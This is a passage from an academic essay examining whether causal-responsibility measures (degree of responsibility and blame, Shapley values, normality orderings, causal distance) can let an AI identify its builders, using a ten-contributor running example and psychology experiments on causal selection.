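Halpern and Pearl's definition classifies each contributor as a cause or not, and if parts of joint causes count, all ten contributors in the running example are causes. Computer scientists, game theorists and philosophers have proposed several ways to score contributors instead, but the ancestor ties for the highest score in most of them. A score might be more useful if it were tiny for the ancestor and large for the engineers, because the gap could then identify the builders without anyone having to choose a cutoff.

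### How far a contributor is from being decisive

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2018, first published in 2004), Chockler and Halpern extend the definition of a cause to give each factor a degree of responsibility for an effect. The degree is 0 if the factor is not a cause. Otherwise it is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we would have to change to make the effect depend on that factor.

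Their main example is an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. Changing any single vote would not have changed the outcome. But if five voters had chosen the loser, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual result is 6–5, k is 0 for each of the six who voted for the winner, so they have degree 1, while the five who voted for the loser have degree 0. If it is 1001–0, each voter has degree 1/501.

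In the running example, the ancestor (A), a Bronze Age farmer, the chip plant (C) and the project lead (L) are but-for causes, so each scores 1, the highest possible score. Each investor scores 1/2, because an investor becomes decisive once the other withdraws. Each of the five engineers who wrote the AI scores 1/3, the lowest score in the example, because an engineer becomes decisive once two of the other four leave.

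The ranking is backwards because a contributor scores high by being irreplaceable. Chockler and Halpern suggest a use for such a score, as a measure of fault tolerance. A component with a degree of 1/3 belongs to a system that can survive two failures, and designers of a reliable system want no component to score high. Sensible managers likewise build teams whose members can cover for each other. If a project has n engineers and needs m of them, each has degree 1/(n−m+1), so hiring a sixth engineer in the running example would lower everybody's score from 1/3 to 1/4, even though the first five would have done the same work. An ancestor's score can't be lowered this way, because nobody can add a substitute for an ancestor.

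The scores also depend on the choice of variables. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw a degree of 1/2 if the model includes only the two throws and the bottle, and 1 if it also includes whose rock hit. Similarly, adding the previous section's variable for the second investor paying without the first raises the first investor's score from 1/2 to 1 and lowers the second's from 1/2 to 0. Replacing the five engineers with a single variable for the team raises the team's score to 1, which only equals the ancestor's.

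Psychologists have found that Chockler and Halpern's measure matches some judgments well. *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) reviews experiments in which people rate, from 0 to 100, how much each member of a team contributed to its result. In a cooking contest where a team needs only one high score, three members who all score highly get lower ratings than a member who is the only one to do so. A model based on the measure predicts the ratings closely. But the participants were comparing teammates who had the same job. How close each cook came to being decisive is a reasonable basis for that comparison, but the experiments give no reason to use it to compare a cook with a more distant cause of the result, such as the cook's grandmother.

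*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2020) uses the measure to divide responsibility when a team's plan fails, and shows that a computer can calculate it quickly for many such plans. A team plan already specifies who is on the team, but an AI looking for its builders has to find out who they are.

### What a contributor could have expected

A second measure from Chockler and Halpern, the degree of blame, takes account of what people knew. Despite the name, it applies equally to good outcomes, and it deliberately leaves out intentions. We list the situations that a person considered possible before acting, each with its own causal model and circumstances, and give each the probability that the person gave it. Then we work out how responsible the act would be for the outcome in each situation, and take the average:

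degree of blame = Σ Pr(M, u) × dr(M, u)

Here (M, u) is a situation, Pr is the probability the person assigns to it, and dr is the degree of responsibility the act would have in it.

Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One has live bullets, the others have blanks, and none of them knows who has the live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. But each should have expected a one-in-ten chance of being the killer, so each has degree of blame 1/10.

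An ancestor who had children in 2000 B.C. assigned little or no probability to an AI resulting, so their degree of blame for the AI is practically 0, although their degree of responsibility is 1. A project lead who approves the project, knowing that it cannot go ahead without approval and expecting it to succeed with probability 0.8, has a degree of blame of 0.8. Degree of blame therefore distinguishes the ancestor from the project lead, which no earlier criterion could do, and it needs no cutoff for how long ago a cause occurred. It also ranks the engineers' parents lower, along with the bus driver who made one of them late.

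Degree of blame also excludes some people who should count as creators. Suppose one of the engineers worked on a secret project and believed the code was for a spam filter. This engineer's degree of blame for the AI is 0, like the ancestor's, though most people would probably still say the engineer helped to build it. By this criterion, the more a company hides a project's purpose from its staff, the fewer builders its AI has, until only a few executives are left.

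Among people who do know what they are making, investors outrank engineers. An investor who is sure that everyone else will do their part has degree of blame 1/2, and an equally confident engineer has 1/3. Doubt raises both figures. If the engineer thinks each of the four colleagues has an even chance of working, and is sure about everything else, the calculation is:

(1/16 × 1/3) + (4/16 × 1/2) + (6/16 × 1) = 25/48

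The engineer's degree of blame is about 0.52. The three terms cover the cases in which four, three or two colleagues work. With fewer than two, the AI doesn't get built. So an engineer who distrusts the rest of the team gets more of the blame than one who trusts it, even if both write the same code.

Degree of blame depends on an agent's beliefs, which can also be false. A marksman who is wrongly certain of having the live bullets has degree of blame 1 and degree of responsibility 0. Similarly, someone who is wrongly certain that the lab could not have succeeded without their letters would count as the AI's main creator. An AI could avoid this by requiring that a creator also be an actual cause. That requirement would not exclude a stranger who knew about the project, could have burned down the data center, and expected the AI to exist if they left it alone. The stranger's restraint is a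 but-for cause of the AI, and the stranger's degree of blame is close to 1. Ancestors are excluded because they did not know about the project, but many living bystanders do know about AI projects.

A person's degree of blame depends on which beliefs are used to assess it. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might argue that the danger is well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to what the doctor should have believed. Different legal theories assess blame using what the person believed beforehand, ought to have believed, or believed afterwards.

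An AI could use the second option to count the engineer on the secret project as a creator again, since the engineer perhaps should have wondered why a spam filter needed so many chips. But the AI would then need a standard for how much curiosity to expect of an engineer, or of night-shift workers at a chip plant, and its causal history does not contain one. It would also need to decide how much blame is enough to make someone a creator. For example, a couple who read science fiction and had a child in 1960 may have thought there was a small chance that the child would build a thinking machine. Some designers might prefer to avoid a cutoff by using the scores to weight people's wishes.

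### Dividing the credit

The ten degrees of responsibility in the running example add up to 5⅔, so they are not shares of anything. Game theorists have a standard way of dividing credit so that it adds up to the whole, the Shapley value. Imagine the contributors joining the project one at a time, in random order. Each contributor's marginal contribution is the difference that their arrival makes, and the Shapley value is the average of this difference over all possible orders. As a formula:

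share of i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include i, n is the number of contributors, and v(S) is what S achieves. In the running example, v(S) is 1 if S is enough to produce the AI and 0 if not. The ten contributors can join in 3,628,800 different orders. In each order, exactly one person's arrival makes the group enough to produce the AI, so a contributor's share is the fraction of orders in which they are that person.

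An engineer completes the AI when the contributors who arrived earlier are A, C, L, at least one investor and exactly two other engineers. There are twelve such groups of six contributors and six such groups of seven. A given group of six arrives first, followed immediately by the engineer, in 6! × 3!/10! = 1/840 of the orders. For a given group of seven, the fraction is 7! × 2!/10! = 1/360. The engineer's share is therefore 12/840 + 6/360 = 13/420, or about 3.1 percent.

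An investor completes the AI by arriving after A, C, L and at least three engineers, but before the other investor. Ten groups of six meet this condition, as do five groups of seven and one group of eight. The fraction for a group of eight is 1/90, so each investor's share is 10/840 + 5/360 + 1/90 = 31/840, or about 3.7 percent. A, C and L equally split the credit left after the engineers' and investors' shares, so each gets 9/35, or about 25.7 percent. The ancestor therefore gets more credit than all five engineers together, who get about 15.5 percent.

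A more complete model makes this worse. The running example has one ancestor, but the real team had many. Adding seven more ancestors gives the project ten indispensable contributors instead of three, which cuts the engineers' joint share from 15.5 percent to 2.1 percent and the lead's from 25.7 percent to 9.6 percent. With a hundred indispensable contributors, the engineers' joint share falls to about 0.005 percent. The engineers and the lead did the same work in each version. Merging the engineers into a single team in the original example, by contrast, raises their share from 15.5 percent to 23.3 percent. Any rule such as "everyone with more than a 5 percent share" would therefore include different people depending on how many ancestors the model lists and how it groups contributors.

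### What the axioms guarantee

People like the Shapley value because it satisfies some attractive conditions. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies it to groups of agents whose actions have uncertain results. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have stopped the first car with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. If both had braked, they would have avoided the crash with probability 0.88, so this is the total responsibility to divide between them. The first car gets 0.64 and the second gets 0.24, because the first had the better chance of preventing the crash.

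Three of the conditions concern fairness:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference that the agents could have made together.
- Symmetry: agents who make the same difference to every group get equal shares.
- Null player: an agent who makes no difference to any group gets nothing.

The null player condition assigns no credit to bystanders who cannot affect the AI in the model. Symmetry, however, guarantees the wrong answer, because it requires equal credit for the ancestor and the lead, whose places in the equation for B are interchangeable.

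The modeler also has to decide whom to list as agents, what outcome to explain, and what to assume about the agents outside a group. For a bad outcome such as a crash, Mu and Najib assume that outsiders do their best to prevent it. In the running example, anyone who has not yet joined therefore withholds their contribution, which gives the shares above. For a desirable outcome, they suggest one could assume that outsiders do their best to bring it about. Every group, even an empty one, then achieves the AI, because the outsiders supply whatever is missing. Nobody's arrival makes a difference, so all ten contributors get 0. The AI would therefore have to decide whether its own existence was a good thing before it could assign shares of credit.

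The choice of outcome matters just as much. Suppose the outcome is that some model this capable exists, and include the rival lab from the previous section, which was ready to release an equally capable model if this team failed. The rival's readiness is enough by itself to ensure this outcome, so the rival gets the credit in every order in which it arrives before the team is complete. This gives it a share of about 79 percent, and the lead's share drops to 4.7 percent. Halpern and Pearl's definition excludes the rival because it released nothing, but the Shapley value depends only on which groups would have been enough to produce the outcome, not on which group produced it.

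This case is also a counterexample to one of the consistency conditions in the same paper. Mu and Najib state that if one outcome implies another, and the second is avoidable, no agent's degree of responsibility is lower for the second than for the first. The existence of this AI implies the existence of some model this capable, and the shares add up to 1 for both outcomes. The rival's share is zero for the first outcome and 79 percent for the second, so at least one other agent's share must be lower for the second.

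Calculating exact shares takes too long when there are many contributors, because each new contributor doubles the number of possible groups. Programs usually estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders in which contributors could be added. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) does this with causal models of several AI agents acting together, taking an average of 0.79 seconds per data set on ordinary processors. Its scenarios were simulations with a known list of agents.

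*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) suggests that it is not always possible to give out all the credit, as the Shapley value does, without giving someone more than they could have foreseen. It sets out four axioms for assigning responsibility in groups of humans and AI agents and argues that they cannot all hold. First, an agent bears responsibility only if it had a causal effect on the outcome. Second, no agent bears more than it could have foreseen. Third, for every outcome, at least one agent's responsibility exceeds some threshold. Fourth, the shares account for all of the responsibility. In the running example, the second and fourth axioms conflict if none of the ten contributors could have foreseen the AI with a probability above 5 percent. The second axiom then allows them at most half the credit in total, but the fourth requires that they receive all of it.

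Going back to a yes-or-no test does not solve the problem either. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes that if we hold people responsible only for what they could individually have prevented, often nobody is responsible for a group decision, just as the but-for test leaves out all five engineers. The paper examines how to decide whether a recent proposal to add further orders of responsibility fills this gap.

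### Whether causation has degrees at all

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, reject the Shapley value for this purpose. They object to one of its defining conditions, additivity, under which an agent's value in two games combined is the sum of its values in each. They argue that combining two situations produces a new causal structure, so there is no reason to expect the old values to carry over.

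Their own measure starts from the idea that a cause is a necessary member of a set of actual events that was sufficient for the effect. Suppose three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. None of the three was necessary for the rescue, but each was necessary to a pair that was sufficient. A contributor either belongs to such a set or doesn't, but some contributors can be necessary to more sets than others, and we can count those sets.

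In the running example, 48 sets of contributors are sufficient. The ancestor, the chip plant and the lead are necessary to all 48, each investor to 16 and each engineer to 18. These counts add up to 266, and dividing by the total gives the shares in the last column:

| Contributor | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share | Share of sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, L (each) | 1 | 25.7% | 18.0% |
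| I1, I2 (each) | 1/2 | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| E1 to E5 (each) | 1/3 | 3.1% | 6.8% |

An engineer now ranks above an investor, the reverse of the order in the other two columns. The difference comes from how each method weighs the groups, not from anything about the project. As before, the shares shrink when we add ancestors. With ten indispensable contributors, the engineers' joint share falls from 34 percent to 15 percent.

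The measure does give credit to the junior engineer from the previous section, who did 60 units of work on a project that needed 80, while a senior engineer did 100. Braham and van Hees divide such quantities into equal pieces and treat each piece as a separate action. With pieces of 20 units, the senior engineer has five and the junior has three, and any four are enough to complete the project. Their shares are 5/8 and 3/8, in proportion to their work. This method requires a common unit, such as liters for toxin in a river, and it is hard to find one that measures both a design idea and six months of debugging.

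Braham and van Hees do not address the question of the ancestor, because they assume we already know which part of the causal chain is relevant. If Smith has a car accident, we can ignore the bad temper of Smith's partner at breakfast, even if it made Smith drive less carefully. An AI looking for its builders does not yet know which causes it can ignore.

Some philosophers doubt that numbers like these measure causation. Kaiserman (2016) takes a middle position in *Causal Contribution*, arguing that causation has no degrees but that causes can contribute to different extents to an effect they jointly produce. If Alice and Bob surround a tree together, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more, but she may have contributed more to the surrounding.

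Sartorio goes further in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*. She summarizes the argument of her article *More of a Cause?* (2019) with the example of a dish of beans with cilantro. The beans make up most of the dish, but any kind would do, while no other herb can replace the small amount of cilantro. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish, and the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which contributed more, and concludes that the question makes no sense. In the running example, the engineers are like the beans and the ancestor is like the cilantro.

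Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, apply this to their own work. Suppose one author had the idea without which there would have been no paper, another put in the most hours on tasks that anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. To the question of who contributed more, they think the only sensible reply is "more what?" They describe at least seven ways to measure degrees of causation and argue that no method can combine them into an overall ranking. Here they rely on a theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 about combining voters' preferences. Arrow showed that no method can do all of the following:

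- produce an overall ranking from any set of individual rankings
- put x above y whenever every individual ranking does
- compare x and y without regard to any third option
- avoid letting one individual ranking always decide the result

Baron and colleagues think a ranking of causes would have to meet all four conditions, with measures such as necessity and sufficiency in place of the voters.

Their opponents include Joshua Goh, whose *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees* replies to Sartorio, and Illari and colleagues, who argue from psychology. Both sides of the psychological dispute cite the same experiments by Kevin O'Neill and others. Baron and colleagues emphasize that people were less confident when they gave middling ratings, which suggests that those ratings expressed doubt about whether something was a cause at all. Illari and colleagues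 point to an experiment about businesses dumping waste, in which adding more polluters lowered the rating of each one but left confidence unchanged. Some participants were 100 percent sure that something was a weak cause, which is hard to explain as doubt, so people do seem to think of causes as stronger and weaker.

Illari and colleagues answer the main objection by accepting that there are several measures of degrees of causation but denying that this matters. A scientist using a map of 108 interacting factors in obesity needs some way to set priorities, and can choose a measure that suits the task. Illari and colleagues agree with their opponents that degrees of causation cannot settle degrees of moral responsibility.

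An AI that needs to identify its principal is in a worse position than the scientist, because the measure it chooses determines whom it will serve. If it measures necessity, the ancestor scores as high as the lead. Sufficiency looks more promising. Baron and colleagues compare a lightning strike with the oxygen in a forest. No fire could start without oxygen, but forests always contain it and seldom burn, whereas lightning made this fire very likely. The ancestor's birth in the Bronze Age is like the oxygen, since the AI was still extremely improbable after it. But designers who chose sufficiency for this reason would be relying on their own knowledge of who the builders are. The contribution that comes closest to being sufficient may also just be the last one, made by whoever started the final training run after everyone else had finished their work.

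## Normality and the causes people single out

A forest fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but people asked what caused one name the match or the lightning and leave out the air. Psychologists call this causal selection. *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) describes it as judging some factors more responsible for an outcome than others, once we know which ones contributed. An AI that has applied Halpern and Pearl's definition to its own past knows which factors contributed, but its list of causes is long and includes both the ancestor and the project lead. Most people could cross off the ancestor at once, and if they follow a rule when they do this, the AI could follow it too.

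### From Mill's whole cause to graded causation

John Stuart Mill thought there was no philosophical basis for singling out one condition as the cause of an event. He held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them". David Lewis called the practice "invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about its principles.

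Courts, however, have to choose which conditions to count as causes. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré looked for the principle behind that choice. They argued that people treat the normal conditions of a situation, such as the oxygen in a forest fire, as background and pick out what is abnormal. In a laboratory chamber that technicians keep free of oxygen, an oxygen leak would be the obvious cause of a fire.

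Halpern suggests formalizing the lawyers' distinction by making the background conditions exogenous, but somebody would then have to classify the ancestor as one of them by hand. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock keep every candidate cause in the model and add a normality ordering, which ranks possible situations by how normal they are. They write s ⪰ s′ if s is at least as normal as s′, and some pairs may be incomparable. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen under morality, law, an institution's policy or the proper working of a machine.

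Their definition uses witnesses. A witness for a cause is the counterfactual situation that shows the dependence, in which we have changed the candidate, perhaps along with some other variables, and the effect is gone. They then make two changes to Halpern and Pearl's account:

- A candidate is a cause only if it has a witness at least as normal as the actual situation.
- One cause is better than another if its best witness, meaning its most normal one, is more normal than the other's.

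For the fire, the ordering is:

(no match, oxygen) ⪰ (match, oxygen) ≻ (match, no oxygen)

The match is a cause because its witness, on the left, is more normal than the actual situation in the middle. The oxygen is not a cause, because its witness, on the right, is less normal than what happened. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller had observed the same bias in 1986. When people imagine an event turning out differently, they tend to change its exceptional features rather than its routine ones.

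### One ordering for the ten contributors

To rank the contributors in the running example, we need a typical value for each variable. Here is one plausible choice:

| Contributor | Typical value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | most adults have children |
| C | 1 | the plant usually fills its orders |
| L | 0 | project leads turn down most proposals |
| I1, I2 | 0 | investors turn down most requests |
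| E1 to E5 | 0 | few engineers ever work on such an AI |

Halpern and Hitchcock offer a rough rule for using typical values to rank situations by normality. One situation is more normal than another if some variables have more typical values in it and none have less typical ones. If each situation is more typical in some respect, the two are incomparable, unless there is a special reason to rank them.

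In the actual case all ten variables equal 1. If the lead refuses and nothing else changes, one variable moves to its typical value and none moves away, so this witness is more normal than the actual case and the lead is a cause. Every witness for the ancestor requires A = 0, which is atypical. Halpern and Hitchcock build on the updated version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, which lets us also remove one investor and two engineers. The resulting witness is more typical than the actual case in three respects but less typical in one, so the two are incomparable and the witness does not qualify. The ancestor is therefore not a cause, and neither is the chip plant.

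The engineers and investors remain causes. The best witness for an engineer removes that engineer, two colleagues and one investor. The best witness for an investor removes both investors and two engineers, and the best witness for the lead removes the lead, one investor and two engineers. Each witness returns four variables to their typical values, so all eight people tie if we only count typical values. Having spare colleagues reduced each engineer's degree of responsibility to 1/3, compared with 1 for the lead, but it doesn't lower the engineers' ranking here.

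The ordering also excludes most bystanders. A stranger who could have burned down the data center would be a cause only through a witness in which the stranger commits arson, which is abnormal. The ordering excludes the saboteur and the guard for the same reason, since their witness has a saboteur at work and nobody on guard.

If we assume these typical values, the criterion gives the answer we wanted without a cutoff. But people may not select causes by normality, and these typical values may not be the right ones.

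### Pens, bookends and motion detectors

The best-known experiment is in Knobe and Fraser's *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008). A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, professors are supposed to buy their own, and both groups take them anyway. One Monday an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Each participant rated one statement from −3 (complete disagreement) to +3 (complete agreement). "Professor Smith caused the problem" averaged 2.2, and the same statement about the assistant averaged −1.2. The problem depended equally on both of them, but only the professor had broken a rule.

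The strict form of the definition reproduces this. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) explains that the actual situation ranks between the two witnesses in normality, so the definition counts only the professor as a cause, not the assistant.

Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment in 2010 with ratings from 1 to 7. Halpern and Hitchcock report averages of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. The professor still rated higher, but only just above the midpoint, so these participants denied that the assistant was the cause more firmly than they agreed that the professor was. In a version where professors may take pens too, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant did the same thing in both versions.

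This effect on the other person also appears in law. In *Carter v. Towne* (1870), a man sold gunpowder to a child, whose mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it. The child was injured, and the court decided that the seller was not the cause because the relatives had been negligent. *Causal Superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) tested whether ordinary people reason like the court. In the first experiment, with 60 participants, Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends while her husband Bill either buys or steals the right half. Participants agreed less that Sue caused the couple to own the pair when Bill stole his half.

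A second experiment, with 120 participants, produced the same effect for a good outcome, the accidental deletion of emails containing viruses. People who only wanted to clear an innocent person of blame would have no reason to deny that the person helped cause a good outcome.

Two more experiments varied the causal structure. In one, Suzy and Billy both arrive at 9 a.m. and set off a motion detector. The detector needs two people in some versions and only one in others, and the boss has either told Billy to come or forbidden it. In the other, a player wins a game through a coin flip and a dice roll, and the roll is either likely or very unlikely to succeed. Abnormality in one contribution lowered people's rating of the other as a cause when both were necessary, but made no difference when either was enough.

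Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, asked about the abnormal contributor instead. They recruited 480 people for each of two experiments and analyzed 426 and 370 after comprehension checks. When both contributors were necessary, breaking a norm raised a contributor's causal rating, as with the pens. When either was enough on its own, breaking a norm lowered the rating, an effect they call abnormal deflation. Theories that trace these judgments to blame have trouble explaining this effect, since the person who behaves worse gets a lower causal rating.

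| Experiment | Who or what participants rated | Structure | Norm broken | Norm kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kominsky and colleagues, bookends | the other contributor | both needed | 3.37 | 4.40 |
| Motion detector | the other contributor | both needed | 2.46 | 4.11 |
| Motion detector | the other contributor | either enough | 4.53 | 4.62 |
| Coin and dice | the other contributor | both needed | 2.88 | 5.19 |
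| Coin and dice | the other contributor | either enough | 4.46 | 4.27 |
| Icard and colleagues, rules | the abnormal contributor | both needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rules | the abnormal contributor | either enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Frequencies | the abnormal contributor | both needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Frequencies | the abnormal contributor | either enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

(All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7. An unlikely event counts as breaking a statistical norm.)

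### Two formulas for the strength of a cause

Icard and colleagues explain their results with a formula. People imagine alternatives, and they imagine normal ones more readily. When they picture the cause as absent, they check whether it was necessary, and when they picture it as present, they check whether it would have been sufficient:

strength = P(absent) × necessity + P(present) × sufficiency

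Here P(present), written P(C) for a cause C, rises with the normality of the cause. Suppose the outcome needs both C and another factor D. Then C's necessity is 1 and its sufficiency is P(D), so its strength is 1 − P(C) + P(C)P(D), which rises as C becomes less normal. Now suppose C and D were both present and either alone was enough for the outcome. Then C's necessity is 0 and its sufficiency is 1, so its strength is P(C), which falls as C becomes less normal.

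Quillien and Lucas think people imagine alternatives that are likely but also close to what happened. For each variable, their model keeps the actual value with probability s, and otherwise samples a value according to its ordinary probability. In simple cases, a cause's strength is its correlation with the effect across many such alternatives. Suppose Alice wins a game by drawing a green ball from a box where one ball in ten is green and a blue ball from a box where four in ten are blue. With s at 0.73, the value that best fits their experiments, the green ball scores about 0.75 and the blue one about 0.58, so the model rates the rarer draw as the stronger cause.

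Quillien and Lucas reanalyzed nine earlier studies and found that their model and Icard and colleagues' model both fitted well. In one of those studies, people judged how much each state that Joe Biden won in 2020 caused his victory. That case is closer to an AI's history than the case of two people in an office. Quillien and Lucas then ran four new experiments with three or more possible causes to separate the models, and their own model did better.

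Both formulas can score the running example. Let every typical value in the ordering above have probability 0.9 and every atypical value 0.1:

| Contributor | Halpern and Hitchcock | Icard and colleagues | Quillien and Lucas |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | cause | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| A, C (each) | not a cause | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| I1, I2 (each) | cause | below 0.001 | 0.14 |
| E1 to E5 (each) | cause | below 0.001 | 0.12 |

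Both formulas score the lead far higher than the ancestor, and the ancestor higher than any engineer. The engineers again score low because there were more of them than needed, so no single engineer was necessary. Icard and colleagues worked out their measure only for two causes, so applying it to ten is a stretch, but the direction of the result agrees with their participants' judgments when either cause was enough. If we replace the five engineers with a single team variable that is as unusual as the lead's approval, the team scores exactly as high as the lead. So the scores from the formulas that best match people's judgments still depend on how the AI happens to group its makers.

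Later work supports the general picture but leaves it incomplete. *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, with 1,008 participants, confirmed two more predictions of Icard and colleagues' formula. One is that breaking a norm raises a person's rating more if the other person has also broken one. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) used a more realistic situation, with uncertain causal links and both near and distant causes. A new model did as well there as the leading ones, but all of them had the same failing.

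### Routine work and broken rules

The engineers count as causes under Halpern and Hitchcock's definition only because the ordering treats their work as unusual. It is unusual in the whole population, but it's routine for the staff of an AI company, whose contracts require it. If we change the typical value of E1 to E5 to 1, any witness for an engineer has at least three people failing to do their jobs, so none of the five engineers counts as a cause. Quillien and Lucas's score for each one falls from 0.12 to about 0.001. The lead's approval may also be routine at a company that releases models on a schedule, and investing is routine for an investor that backs every large AI company. If we treat those actions as typical too, none of the ten is a cause.

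An anonymous referee of Halpern and Hitchcock's paper worried that a typical event whose absence would be atypical could never count as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations already treat all causes equally, and that the concept of actual causation is useful partly because it is selective. This defense is reasonable when we want to explain a fire. But the people who build something are typically skilled employees doing what they were hired to do, and a criterion for identifying builders must include them.

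Breaking a rule, by contrast, makes someone more likely to count as a cause. Suppose the chip plant shipped its chips in violation of an export ban. The typical value of C is now 0, so the plant has a witness that is more normal than the actual case, and if everyone else's work was routine, the plant is the AI's only cause. A clerk who typed an extra zero on the chip order would also qualify if the project turned out to need that many chips. So would a safety officer who had a duty to stop the project and forgot. A journalist may well call any of them *the* cause of the AI's existence, but nobody would say that the clerk built it.

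Considering normality doesn't rule out every distant ancestor as a cause of the AI. Among the thousands of ancestors of an engineering team, some must have had the relevant child in breach of a vow, a law or a custom. For a monk sworn to celibacy, having no children is normal, so he has an acceptable witness and counts as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock's method weakens a cause that works through a long chain of unusual conditions, but doesn't eliminate it. Ancestors who broke no rules can still count too, because whether having children was normal depends on the comparison group. It was common among Bronze Age adults, but may have been uncommon among everyone born in that period, since so many died young.

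The purpose of causal selection helps explain these mistakes. *Invariance and Causation by Absence* (2021) contrasts two hypotheses about it. The first is that people look for dependence that holds in other circumstances, which helps with prediction. This gives normality no large role. The second is that people look for something to change if they want a different outcome, which makes abnormal factors natural targets. An AI trying to identify its principal has neither purpose, because it doesn't need to know how to repeat its own creation or prevent it.

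The experiments also asked who *caused* an outcome, never who *made* something. *Two types of typicality* assumes, without arguing for it directly, that when people say a person caused something, they usually mean something closer to the person being responsible for it. If so, the pen experiment shows whom people hold responsible when the pens run out. "Who built this house?" seems to be a different kind of question. If the carpenter used stolen timber, the theft may have been necessary and was certainly abnormal, but the answer is still the carpenter.

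### Whose norms the AI would use

An AI that uses normality despite these problems needs a normality ordering, and people don't all have the same one. Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found in 2008 that people with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia disagreed along the same lines about what the people involved had caused. Building powerful AI is also morally controversial. Someone who thinks the work is wrong will see the engineers as abnormal, and someone who thinks it is an ordinary job will not, so the two could agree on every fact of the AI's history and still disagree about who caused it. Norms can also be very local. In an example from *Absence and Abnormality*, a man causes shock by not wearing a yarmulke in a synagogue, though not wearing one would cause no shock in most other buildings.

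Halpern and Hitchcock accept that their account makes actual causation partly subjective. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), they say that the causal model represents the objective core and that normality adds to it. They think people can criticize an assignment of defaults on rational grounds, so the choice isn't arbitrary.

A stronger reply applies to an AI that is supposed to serve people, because "the people who built you" is a human phrase whose meaning depends on how humans use it. If they rely on shared norms to decide whom it covers, an AI that used some neutral standard instead would misread its instructions. An AI can learn these norms as it learns other facts about people, and people reveal them whenever they explain something. *Learning from explanations* found that listeners who know how a situation works can use the cause a speaker mentions to infer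 how normal that cause was. An AI could do the same with the many explanations people have written.

I think this reply succeeds for matches and oxygen, where practically everybody agrees.

People agree less about what is normal in AI projects, where the norms are new and contested. To settle a disagreement, the AI would have to decide whose sense of normality counts before it knows whose wishes it is supposed to follow. Taking a majority view across humanity would give an answer, but that answer could change as AI work becomes more familiar. The engineers of an early system might then stop counting as its makers because their job had become common.

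Using the lab's own norms would give whoever writes its policies some control over the result. Changing only the department's rule about who may take pens lowered the professor's rating and raised the assistant's. An executive could likewise make an indispensable colleague's contribution abnormal by forbidding it. If the colleague did the work anyway, the AI would have more reason to treat that person as its maker than if the executive had authorized the work.

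## Closeness in time, in steps and in law

Many people would say that a Bronze Age farmer is too far from the AI to have built it, because the AI came four thousand years later and a great deal had to happen first. On this view, the builders are the causes closest to the AI. "Close" could mean close in time, in number of steps in the causal graph, or in what lawyers call proximity. Courts have tried rules of each type, since they also find far more causes of a harm than they can use when deciding who should pay for it.

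### Counting steps

In the graph of a causal model, an arrow runs from each variable to every variable whose equation mentions it. We can define a contributor's distance from the AI as the number of arrows on the shortest path to B. All ten contributors in the running example have distance 1, because the equation for B mentions each of them. This measure works better in a more realistic model, where the farmer acts only through descendants. At 25 years per generation, the farmer is about 160 generations from the engineers, while each engineer is still one arrow from the AI.

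But these distances depend on how we draw the model. Suppose everyone else has done their part, so the AI exists exactly when the project lead approves. Here are two models of that situation:

- Short model: B = L
- Long model: M = L and B = M

M equals 1 if the lead's message of approval arrives. Substituting L for M in the long model gives B = L, so any change to L has the same effect on B in both models. But the lead is one step from the AI in the short model and two steps from it in the long one. We can make the path as long as we like by adding the moment when the message leaves, the server that forwards it and the engineer who opens it. All these events happened, so none of the models is false.

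The same method also works in reverse. The running example puts the ancestor, a farmer, one step from the AI by leaving out everyone in between. If a modeler also splits an engineer's contribution into writing the code, having it reviewed, merging it and running it, the farmer is closer to the AI than the engineer.

Counting only people would remove most of this freedom, because a message or a server would no longer add a step. But an engineer's mother and a lead who acts through that engineer would then each be separated from the AI by one person. If two layers of managers separate the lead from the engineer, the lead is as far from the AI as the engineer's great-grandparents, so any limit that includes this lead also includes them.

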